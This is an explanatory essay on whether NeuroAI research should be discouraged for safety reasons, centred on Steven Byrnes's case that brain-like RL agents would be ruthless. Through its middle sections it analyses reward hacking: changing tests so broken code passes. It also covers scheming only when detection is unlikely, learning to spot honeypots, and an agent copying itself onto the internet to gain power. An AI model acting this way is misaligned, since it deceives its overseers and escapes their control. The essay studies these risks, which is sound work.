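# Should neuroscience-inspired AI research be discouraged on safety grounds?

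## What is being asked, and what counts as neuroscience-inspired AI

Neuroscience-inspired AI research, also called NeuroAI, uses findings about brains to design, train or inspect AI systems. The two fields have long exchanged ideas. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research puts the high point of this exchange around 2013, when the AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games using methods partly inspired by memory replay and dopamine signals in the brain. The safety debate is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could work out how to do almost anything people can, including things nobody showed it. People who worry about AGI disagree on whether brain research makes a good outcome more or less likely.

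Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that the human cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and that an AGI built on it would probably be a catastrophe. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that he "desperately" hopes the people trying to reverse-engineer it "continue to fail", at least until there is a much better plan for making such AI safe. By contrast, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, treats humans as a model for safe AI, because they are the only known general intelligences and can cooperate and explore the world safely. In their summary of the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues call for dramatically faster recording, simulation and analysis of brains, early enough to matter before more advanced AI arrives.

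Neither side opposes neuroscience. Byrnes studies the brain for a living, and Mineault and colleagues list his programme among the "prescient" proposals that preceded theirs.

Byrnes did a physics postdoc at Harvard and worked at Draper, a non-profit applied physics laboratory, before he took up AGI safety in 2021, according to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. He is now at the Astera Institute, and Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90%. Patrick Mineault is a computational neuroscientist who worked at Google, Meta and the Quebec institute Mila before he became NeuroAI lead at the Amaranth Foundation, according to The Transmitter's *Patrick Mineault*. Amaranth, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap. Some of the roadmap's fifteen authors work for organisations that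 build the brain-mapping tools it recommends funding, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Most people in AI safety belong to neither camp. Byrnes thinks more than 95% of them expect today's language models to develop more or less smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. This figure is his impression, not a survey result. If he is roughly right, most of the field has had little reason to think about brain-like AI.

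### Alignment, reward and imitation

Byrnes defines alignment in *The technical alignment problem* as the problem of making an AGI with the motivations its designers intended. Even a competent system that fully understands what its designers wanted can have different motivations.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to give a system goals. The system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and comes to favour actions that lead to more of it. The reward function, which the designers write or train, sets the reward for each event. For example, a chess program could receive one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Because the reward may come long after the action that led to it, many RL systems also learn a value function, a running estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation.

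Byrnes is concerned with a variety called model-based actor-critic RL. The agent has a learned model of the world. It proposes a plan, uses the model to predict the results, and scores that prediction with the value function (the "critic"). It acts on plans that score well. Afterwards it uses the reward it received to correct the value function, and anything it failed to predict to correct the world model. Such an agent can find a plan that no human has demonstrated, and nothing in the procedure itself rules out a plan that hurts someone.

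Language models get most of their ability in a different way. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human-made text. The network can then write by outputting its predictions. Further training makes it useful, partly through people's ratings of its answers and partly through RL on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Byrnes calls the first stage imitative learning, in which the system learns to output what a human would in the same situation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) credits this stage with almost all of what language models can do, and also with their comparative mildness, because the humans they imitate are mostly not ruthless. A commenter on the essay objected that RL makes up a growing part of the training.

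Brains and language models also differ in continual learning, which means lasting change in a system's knowledge and goals while it is in use. Spending a month on a new branch of mathematics changes a person's brain. A language model's internal settings ordinarily stay the same from one question to the next, though the model can keep notes and work from them.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2024, Byrnes divides the brain similarly. He assigns the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to a learning subsystem, which starts out random and acquires all its knowledge within a lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of a steering subsystem, which the genome specifies in detail. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain and to eat when hungry, which work roughly like a reward function. Some of these drives are social, such as compassion,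 the wish to fit in, and spite.

Not everyone accepts this anatomy. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, says the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly shares his view that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to reject it, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex.

If the division is right, a programmer could copy the learning subsystem and leave out the human drives. The code would have what Byrnes calls a reward function slot, and the programmer could put anything in it. So "brain-like AI" here means AI that gets its competence from the same kind of learning and planning algorithms as the human brain, whether or not it has human drives. Such an AI might turn out kind, or it might be a ruthless agent, one that pursues its goals with no intrinsic concern for people or norms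 and deceives or harms people whenever that serves its goals. Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless somebody discovers how to prevent that.

### Six activities under one label

"NeuroAI" is a loose term. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Sejnowski and colleagues, 2026) has authors ranging from neurobiologists to chip designers. The term covers at least six different activities, and someone could sensibly want less of one and more of another.

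Byrnes warns about copying the brain's learning and planning algorithms. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and notes that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. None of the simulations built on those theories has a practical use today, but a programmer could turn a correct and complete theory into a program that could do what a cortex does, from vision to founding companies. The same worry applies to machine-learning researchers who have no interest in brains, because they might find the same algorithm while looking for a successor to language models.

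Copying the brain's innate drives is a different project. Researchers need to work out what the brain rewards, but not necessarily how the cortex learns from the reward. Byrnes himself is working on this, and *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes his plan to reverse-engineer human social instincts and put them, or something inspired by them, into an AGI's reward function. Mineault and colleagues make a related proposal to infer the brain's reward functions from neural recordings and behaviour.

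Other researchers train or adjust AI on brain recordings. The AI may be an ordinary network, with the recordings serving as extra data that might make its internal representations more like human ones. An abstract in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* mentions a small example from 2026, in which Short and colleagues used EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp to change how much weight a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) gives to different parts of its input. The experiment did not give the network a cortex-like way of learning.

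Using neuroscience methods to inspect an existing AI system is further still from building a brain-like agent. Mineault and colleagues recount how researchers found units in an existing image-recognition network that seemed to respond to curves. The researchers showed the network curves of varying angle and bend and plotted the units' responses, much as physiologists do with cells in the visual cortex. They then built a circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings.

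Mapping or emulating whole brains is harder to classify. A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system, and Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that one once expected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost closer to $30 million. A whole brain emulation would simulate the mapped brain in software. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) considered emulation as a possible route to safe AI. A faithful emulation of a person would have that person's drives as well as the learning machinery, so it is not the agent with an empty reward slot that Byrnes fears. But someone could use a good wiring diagram of the cortex to work out its algorithm and then discard the rest.

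Brain-like ("neuromorphic") chips imitate the way neurons signal in brief pulses, usually to save energy. They play almost no part in the argument about danger. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. If so, ordinary hardware is already good enough, and only the algorithm is missing.

### The case for discouragement, in four premises

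The case for discouraging this research rests on differential development, the principle that research that reduces risk should be sped up relative to research that increases it. Both sides use this principle. Mineault and colleagues present their programme as a "differential path" to safer AI. *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger*, a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, raises the opposite worry, that many more people are in a position to use an insight about the brain to make AI more capable than to make it safe. The principle supports discouraging the research only if all of the following hold.

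1. Brain-like agents would be harder to align than other kinds of advanced AI.
2. The likely alternative to them is safer.
3. The research would bring brain-like AI appreciably closer.
4. Discouragement would work, at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims hold. If brain-like agents are no harder to align, there is no special reason to avoid them. If the alternative is just as bad, discouragement replaces one danger with another. Research that would not hasten brain-like AI does no harm of this kind. And a policy that fails, or does more harm than good, is a bad policy even if the danger is real. None of the people named so far asserts all four claims.

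Mineault and colleagues deny that brain-like agents would be harder to align. They think evolution built constraints into human brains that let people live in societies, and that engineers might transfer some of these to machines. They concede that humans wage war and have many biases, that naive copying would reproduce these flaws, and that some ways of copying neural systems could raise the risk, so they propose copying selectively. Byrnes could accept much of this, since he also wants to copy the good drives, but he denies that they come with the intelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about which parts of the brain people will copy, and in what order.

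Byrnes is easiest to misread on the premise about the alternative. The best support for that premise comes from Cohen and Hutter, who argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. This supports the case for language models so long as their power comes from imitation. Byrnes agrees that imitation makes models mild, but when the imaginary optimist in his 2026 essay asks whether sticking to language models would therefore be safe, he answers "Alas, no." He argues that either the models stay imitators and never reach superintelligence, so someone eventually builds it another way, or someone changes them until they can go far beyond human data, and the ruthlessness returns.

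He still hopes that the reverse-engineers fail, because he thinks AGI would be better later than sooner, with more alignment work done first. For him, the alternative to brain-like AI now is brain-like AI later. This supports a weaker version of the premise, in which discouraging the research gives alignment work more time, and it requires no confidence in language models.

Views differ on how much the research affects when AGI arrives, and Byrnes is at one extreme. He thinks that once a brain-like system does anything that looks relevant to AGI, superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. People who expect language models to reach AGI first have no reason to agree that cortex research determines the date. Marblestone still believes that studying the brain may help AI, but he says that the transformer drew little from it and that neuroscience remains primitive. Mineault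 and colleagues themselves call it a justified criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI. If brain research is too slow to make AI dangerous, it is probably also too slow to make it safe, with the likely exception of inspection methods, which researchers can apply to current systems.

The last premise has the fewest supporters. Byrnes thinks the work leading to AGI is done by researchers who play with toy models and publish their results openly, and he considers regulation of that work so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He thinks public campaigns against AI may even backfire because they focus on language models, so a researcher working on a more powerful replacement can say that he dislikes language models too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that a pause would be great if it succeeded, then proceeds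 on the assumption that it has failed. Mineault and colleagues give reason to think that discouraging the research would sacrifice large benefits, since the same recordings and tools could speed up treatments for neurological disease even if none of their hopes for AI safety come true.

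## The argument that brain-like agents would be ruthless

Byrnes thinks the danger of brain-like AGI comes from how it would choose its actions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he classifies its algorithm as an undiscovered variety of model-based actor-critic RL. He expects its safety problems to resemble those of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero more than those of a language model. MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to plan its moves.

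### How the agent decides and learns

A hypothetical agent repairs software for a company and earns reward when a program passes its tests. It has found a bug and is considering whether to repair the faulty code or change the tests so that the faulty code passes.

The world model might predict that the repair will take a day and that changing the tests will take a minute. The agent carries out whichever plan its value function scores higher, and then corrects the value function in the light of the reward that follows. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, uses this error:

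error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the agent acted, and s′ ("s prime") is the situation afterwards. V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's estimates of future reward from each, and r is the reward received in between. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes reward count for less the later it comes. So r + γV(s′) is a revised estimate of the value of s, made one step later, and the error is this revised estimate minus the original estimate, V(s).

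Suppose the agent values its situation at 5, receives no reward, and moves to a situation it values at 8. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Things are going better than the agent estimated, so even without a reward it raises V(s) by a fraction of the error, perhaps a tenth, to 5.22. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards in this way from the rewarded event to the steps that led to it, and the agent comes to favour the early steps of plans that are rewarded much later.

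Reward should not train the world model in the same way. Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of a camper who has a bad encounter with a spider in the outback. The experience should make camping there less attractive to him, but it should not make his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Brains therefore do much processing that the main reward signal does not train. A brain-like agent would likewise update its beliefs based on what happens and its values based on reward.

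The agent chooses plans using its value function, which the reward function corrects only afterwards. This matters when a plan would change the agent. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes asks whether an agent that values human flourishing would trick itself into believing that people were flourishing. He thinks not, because the agent would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up would not tape a paper circle to the ceiling and train himself to believe that it is the moon.

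### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

Byrnes gives his most direct version of the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. An AI that could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, would have to find useful actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. It could not do that by chance, and Byrnes thinks only two other explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates people, who have already found actions that work, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism.

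A commenter asked how anyone knows that there are only two methods. Another replied that decades of research have produced no third method that works, which is evidence that there are only two but not proof. Someone else proposed learning from surprise as a third, since people constantly change their minds when something surprises them, and this looks like neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. In an actor-critic agent, though, the world model is the part that learns from surprise. This learning improves the agent's predictions but doesn't determine which predicted outcomes the agent will try to bring about.

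Byrnes then rules out imitation for brain-like agents. A language model that predicts the next letter can output that letter, but a brain that predicts the next word it will hear can't turn that prediction directly into speech. Speaking the word takes motor commands to the larynx, which a prediction about sound does not contain. People do copy each other, but Byrnes says that they do it because they want to, and he traces that desire back to reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

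If that is right, watching people teaches the agent facts but not values. In Byrnes's example, a man called Ahmed stands in a queue and gets an ice cream a few minutes later. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing there leads to ice cream, and will join the queue if it already wants ice cream. It may also learn what Ahmed is thinking and feeling without caring about him, just as a hunter can work out what an animal is thinking in order to kill it. By the same reasoning, an agent could read everything people have written about ethics and become an expert on what they approve of without coming to want to behave that way.

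The last step in the argument is that the agent's search ranks plans by their scores, so a consideration that does not affect the score does not affect the choice. If one plan scores 6.0 and harms nobody, and another scores 6.1 and ruins a bystander, the agent picks the second unless the harm lowers its score. Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". An algorithm given the objective that it is good for a person to be happy will look for whatever makes happiness most probable, which may include drugging the person by force. He adds that people who built RL and planning systems before language models dominated the field will confirm that their systems behaved this way whenever they worked.

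The callousness, however, comes from the value function rather than the search. If the value function gave enough weight to the bystander, an agent using the same search would go just as far to protect him. Byrnes accepts this, and says that evolution did something similar for humans. His conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would instil such concern in a powerful agent. It depends very little on neuroscience, because the argument applies to any strong planner with the usual kind of reward function. Byrnes extends it to future language models if RL comes to supply most of their competence. Brain-like agents are a special case because they would have no imitation stage to begin from.

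Some people who expect agents of this type are much less worried. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading RL researchers, predicted an "era of experience" in which AI learns mostly from the results of its own actions. They suggested that researchers already know, at least in outline, how to make such AI obey people or care about them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably take this form but strongly rejects that suggestion.

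### Two ways for the goal to go wrong

Two gaps separate what a programmer wants from what the agent pursues, and both have a long history in RL. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a primer by Byrnes, describes the one between the programmer's intention and the reward function. If the function rewards behaviour the programmer did not want, the agent learns that behaviour. Researchers call this specification gaming, reward hacking or outer misalignment.

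The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished. *Foom & Doom 2* describes another program, which paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The problem is now standard teaching material. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

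*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, studies reward functions that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Rewarding passed tests is an example, since the company only cares about tests because they usually indicate working software. The paper constructs a simple mathematical example in which even a slight confusion of this kind leads to severe misalignment. This shows that small errors can be disastrous, but not how often they are.

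The other gap is between the reward function and what the agent learned from it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation or inner misalignment, and the usual illustration is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but an agent could earn it either by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right.

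These cases are limited evidence about brain-like agents. Neither the boat agent nor the CoinRun agents planned with a learned world model, and none of them deceived anyone. Byrnes himself thinks people exaggerate goal misgeneralisation because they picture a system that stops learning after training. An agent that kept learning would get no reward when it ran past the coin, and its value function would soon improve.

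He makes two exceptions. One is an action that the agent cannot undo, such as editing its own reward function or releasing a copy of itself, because the correction comes too late. The other is an experience that the agent deliberately avoids, as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming someone who craves it. The agent then never collects the evidence that would correct its value function.

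More thorough training does not remove the problem. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, argues that learning tends to fit the agent's motives to the reward function too well, so that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. For example, if the function includes human feedback, the agent may force people to give it positive feedback. An imperfect fit would instead leave the agent with goals that nobody chose.

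### Why punishment may teach concealment

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that punishing bad behaviour will not correct the errors if the reward function is behaviourist, meaning that it depends only on what an observer could see from outside, namely the agent's actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist, including a game score and a network that people have trained to grade an AI's answers. He argues that all of them will eventually lead a capable agent to scheme, which means to act cooperatively while watching for a chance to do something terrible, because they can penalise cheating only when somebody or something detects it.

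The software agent can show how this works. Suppose the honest repair is worth 6. Changing the tests is worth 10 if nobody notices and −20 if the supervisors do notice. If p is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

This is greater than 6 when p is below 4/30, or about 13%. If the company raises the penalty to 100, the expected value of cheating becomes 10 − 110p, and the threshold falls to 4/110, or about 4%. The agent will then cheat less often, but it will still value an undetected cheat at 10 and an honest repair at 6. No finite penalty changes that, because the penalty never applies to an undetected cheat.

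Whether an agent cheats depends heavily on how well it can tell situations apart. Suppose the supervisors catch half of all cheating on weekdays and 2% on weekends, and that the agent works equally often on both. An agent that cannot tell the days apart faces an average detection rate of 26%. Cheating is then worth 2.2 to it, less than honest work, so it is always honest. An agent that can tell them apart calculates that cheating is worth −5 on weekdays and 9.4 on weekends, so it cheats only on weekends. Both agents have the same reward, and the supervisors would have been right to trust the less capable one.

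Some people hope that training will favour the simpler rule, "be honest", over "be honest unless nobody will find out". Byrnes points out that a program like MuZero can already learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He sees no reason why a far more capable agent could not learn an exception that is rewarded just as reliably.

Supervisors might also set honeypots, which are fake, secretly monitored opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends using them as a check but doubts that they would change the agent's motives. A prisoner whom the guards catch and punish several times still wants to be free, and he will leave if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. An agent that falls for a honeypot would likewise learn that this opportunity was a trap and become better at recognising traps.

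To get from cheating on tests to catastrophe, Byrnes notes that a secret copy of the agent, loose on the internet and gathering money and power, would help with almost any goal. The copy could buy computing power for practice if the goal is to win video games, or run experiments and hire ghostwriters if the goal is to write an excellent scientific paper. Byrnes admits that this part of the argument is not airtight, since RL does not reliably find the best strategy, especially in something as complicated as the real world. He also limits his claim to what the agent would do if it were confident of success, and does not address whether it would ever get the opportunity.

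One commenter objects that training gives credit for reward only over a limited period, so a scheme to gain power that succeeds after that period earns nothing. Byrnes accepts this for today's RL but not for brain-like agents, which could value outcomes they have only imagined. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Other researchers would shorten the agent's horizon on purpose. Under a proposal called MONA, an overseer judges in advance how useful each step will be in the long run, and later results never affect the reward. A scheme that the overseer would not approve of therefore cannot earn any reward. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doubts that it can produce a sufficiently capable agent. That objection leaves MONA open as a safer design for anyone who would accept less capability.

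Byrnes had argued that AI assistants supervising the agent would miss some cheating, so the agent would still learn to cheat when it could. The same commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them, and that Byrnes was treating the hostile AI as flawless while finding weaknesses in every helpful one. In the software example, honesty would always be the better plan if the assistants kept the detection rate above 13% in every situation the agent could find. Byrnes rewrote part of his essay in response, and now grants that assistants might keep the agent from getting far toward scheming. He maintains that it would still want to cheat if it were certain of getting away with it. Such an agent could be safe for years in a well-run laboratory, as long as the supervision kept up with it.

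Another commenter proposes making the agent pessimistic about plans whose value it is unsure of. It could estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from each score. A scheme with an estimated value of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 would then score −10 and lose to an honest repair. The agent could still try new ideas after finding a safe way to learn more about them. This looks like a good defence against goal misgeneralisation, where the danger comes from strange plans that the value function has never evaluated. It helps less if undetected cheating has been rewarded many times, because the agent is then no longer uncertain about its value.

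Byrnes hopes to avoid the problem by using reward functions that respond to what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. He believes human social drives work this way. But a third commenter suggested that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it might learn to fake good behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity rewards also depend on an agent's inner state, and he thinks they make alignment harder.

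### Turner's objection

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on RL, disputed the common assumption that RL produces agents that want reward. He argued that reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. The robot will not necessarily want someone to press the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidies up.

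Three years later, language models were cheating on coding tasks, and many people thought this proved Turner wrong. He replies in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the models were finding unintended ways to complete tasks, which is specification gaming, rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led the model Claude towards tampering with its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter agreed that pure reward-seekers have not appeared, but thought that OpenAI's o3 did seem to want to "solve the task" by means its users would reject, and that more of this could make RL dangerous for much the same reasons.

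Turner's essay dealt with algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without planning through a world model. He expected similar conclusions for many planning systems, but thought the answer probably depends on how much of the computation is search at the moment of decision. A brain-like agent would do a great deal of such search. According to a question posted on LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern Branwen holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The person asking wanted proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even when it starts as a very improbable habit, because reward is what the different tasks have in common. An agent that learns only one task can do well by caring about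 that task. The model does not yet show that real systems behave like this.

Byrnes's argument does not depend on Turner being wrong. He says it works even if the agent wants to write a good paper and has no interest in its reward, because a powerful copy of itself on the internet would help with the paper too. Turner's tidying robot is no kinder than one that wants reward, because it cares about rubbish and nothing described so far would make it care about a person standing between it and the bin.

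Turner's view does raise another problem for Byrnes. If reward strengthens whatever the agent was already doing, the order of its experiences matters. The software agent might earn all its early rewards through honest repairs and come to value code that works. If it later realised that it could change the tests, that plan would look bad by its current values, because the code would still be broken. It might also predict that trying the plan would teach it to like cheating, and avoid it for that reason too, like the person who refuses the drug. Byrnes has already accepted that agents can avoid experiences in this way.

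He would probably answer that the agent cannot learn to dislike cheating without first cheating a little. He thinks small lapses lead gradually to large ones, as from flattery to manipulation, or from leaving out a detail to hiding what one has done, and that the agent will benefit from some of the small ones before it understands how they are changing it. Much therefore depends on whether decent values can form before the agent starts to benefit from lapses. Nobody has a brain-like agent to test this on, and the toy models are not enough to settle it.

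### Why most people are not ruthless

Human brains seem to be an obvious counterexample. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, people are model-based RL agents, and most of them do not lie and steal whenever it would benefit them. He says in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that this is a real question for pessimists like him and that the existing answers are unsatisfying.

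Byrnes's own answer is an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. It feels good when someone you are with seems pleased with you, and bad when she seems displeased. The brain extends this response to times when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day. It would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is looking. He does not expect this pride in a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button each time it obeys a rule, because the robot would learn to want someone to notice it obeying.

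Byrnes treats human decency as a product of the reward function, and thinks an AI would have nothing like it unless programmers put it there. Callous sociopaths, who have very little of the drive behind that decency, offer some support for this view. They can be intelligent, plan well and understand other people's feelings, which suggests that general intelligence does not bring concern for others with it. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people accidentally taught them to fake it better. A commenter who broadly agreed with his 2026 essay added that even people who are not sociopaths are often ruthless when they have enough power to get away with it.

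Some readers reject the question itself. One complained that it treats every kind impulse as a restraint on an underlying psychopath. People also act out of curiosity, playfulness, love of beauty and attachment to particular places, and the reader thought any complex mind in a rich environment would develop a similar mixture. But an agent could have all these motives and still lack concern for others. The reader's suggestion weakens Byrnes's case only if concern for others develops from experience without any innate push towards it, and the existence of intelligent sociopaths is evidence against that.

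Approval Reward also complicates Byrnes's argument about long-term scheming. He cites his son's thirty-year career plan as evidence that brains can plan far beyond anything their rewards have covered. Yet in the later essay he says that people nearly always keep to long plans because of approval they feel now. An eighteen-year-old who wants to be a doctor takes a chemistry class partly because it already makes her proud, and someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about it. If human planning depends this much on immediate approval, it is weaker evidence of how an agent without Approval Reward would pursue a distant goal. Byrnes expects such an agent to act directly on its preferences about the future, as he thinks sociopaths and unusually "agentic" people sometimes do. He may be right, but the evidence from these people is narrower and less familiar than the example of his son suggests.

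### Motives that are not about outcomes

Byrnes is less pessimistic than some of his allies, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *Foom & Doom 2* gives one reason. A purely consequentialist agent cares only about the state of the world after it has finished acting, but an agent can also have preferences about the action itself. Someone who wants to be a good friend wants to act like one now, and may put all of his intelligence into doing so. He is not grudgingly following a rule while looking for loopholes. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would need some preferences about outcomes to achieve anything ambitious, but could stably hold preferences about its actions as well.

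If Byrnes is right, an AI can be highly capable without being completely ruthless. He considers reasons why the two might go together anyway. One is that ruthless AIs might outcompete the rest, but he replies that an AI with mixed motives could still be capable enough to stop any rival from being built. The mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, and Byrnes is confident that the equivalent of a million sped-up copies of him could do this. Another is that an agent's desires about outcomes might gradually crowd out its other desires as it reflects on them. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or overstated, though he is unsure.

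Byrnes takes the remaining reason more seriously. Training selects for high reward, and the agent that gets the most may be one that pursues reward or its results by any available means. He calls this "real and scary" for brain-like agents because programmers nearly always use behaviourist reward functions, which depend only on behaviour. An agent might be able to value honesty for its own sake, but such a function will give it more reward for appearing honest and cheating when it can. Byrnes's confidence that brain-like agents would be ruthless is therefore a prediction about which reward functions programmers will use. He thinks a better one probably exists, and he is trying to find it.

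## Whether language models are the safer alternative

Language models begin with pretraining, a stage of imitation that a brain-like agent would lack. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes it as "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If somebody on the internet gave a patient answer to a beginner's question, a network that can predict the answer can also give it, without first needing a reason to be patient.

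This affects how much we can infer from a model's good behaviour. Most people who act kindly are not preparing a betrayal, and the text they write reflects that. A model that continues such text will usually stay kind when circumstances change. Byrnes thinks users of the early chatbots were right to take their niceness more or less at face value. Users could not judge a brain-like agent without social drives this way, because it would be nice only when that served its goals.

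Imitation does not guarantee good behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened users in 2023, and Byrnes believes its developers had trained it by imitation alone. He describes its craziness as very human. People have written plenty of threats, and the training text also contains a lot of fiction. He claims only that imitation produces something like the human range of behaviour, in which total ruthlessness is rare.

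### How much of the ability comes from imitation

If imitation makes models mild, it matters how much of their behavior still comes from imitation. Byrnes puts the share at 99% in *Foom & Doom 2* and gives a partly made-up example of someone asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof. The table shows his guesses for the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training, along with each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

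| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Training on ratings by people or AI | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 bits. The two later stages add 8.2 bits, which is 5% of the total of about 164. Byrnes's figures therefore give imitation about 95% of the credit, rather than the 99% he states. That difference hardly affects his argument, but the choice of starting point matters more. In a later version he credits imitation with 322 bits and RL with 10, which implies a starting chance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A random network is less likely to type a long proof by accident than a short one, so imitation gets a larger share of the credit just because the proof is longer. Many of the bits credited to imitation also come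 from learning to write words and sentences at all.

A small share of the bits can still make a large difference to safety. The later stages in the example multiply the chance of a correct proof by 300. If pretraining left a model with a 0.1% chance of scheming in some situation, and later training happened to favour scheming as strongly as correct proofs, the chance of scheming would also rise to 30%. Imitation would still account for 95% of the bits.

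One of Byrnes's readers made a similar objection, arguing that a model spends bits on facts unrelated to alignment, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while its goals and dispositions may take up very few. Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goals too. A model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, such continuations become actions directed at humanlike goals. The reader thought more RL could produce either a ruthless agent with some leftover human habits or an eager, human-like character with some ruthless instincts. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view.

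In August 2026 Byrnes gave evidence for his earlier claim that language models still get most of their power from imitation. RL provides little information for the computing it uses, because a model may write pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, while pretraining corrects its prediction of every piece of text. Byrnes estimated that if RL took up half the computing, it might supply 0.01% of the information. He also pointed out that the reasoning that models write before answering is still mostly readable. RL generally rewards the answer and ignores the reasoning, so a model shaped mainly by RL should have drifted into writing strings of words that mean nothing to people. AI companies also still pay experts for examples for their models to imitate.

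Readers challenged Byrnes on two of these points. One asked why companies spend so much on RL if it contributes so little. Byrnes answered that RL makes a small change that companies badly want, and that the only cheaper way to get it is to copy a model that already has it. Another reader said that readable reasoning could conceal new ways of thinking, since mathematicians also express new insights in familiar words. Byrnes accepted that some of this could be happening. But he thinks RL has changed language models far less than a person changes between her first number theory class as a teenager and the time, many years later, when she understands the most advanced parts of the subject. As a teenager, she could not read her later notes at all.

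### Whether RL teaches models anything new

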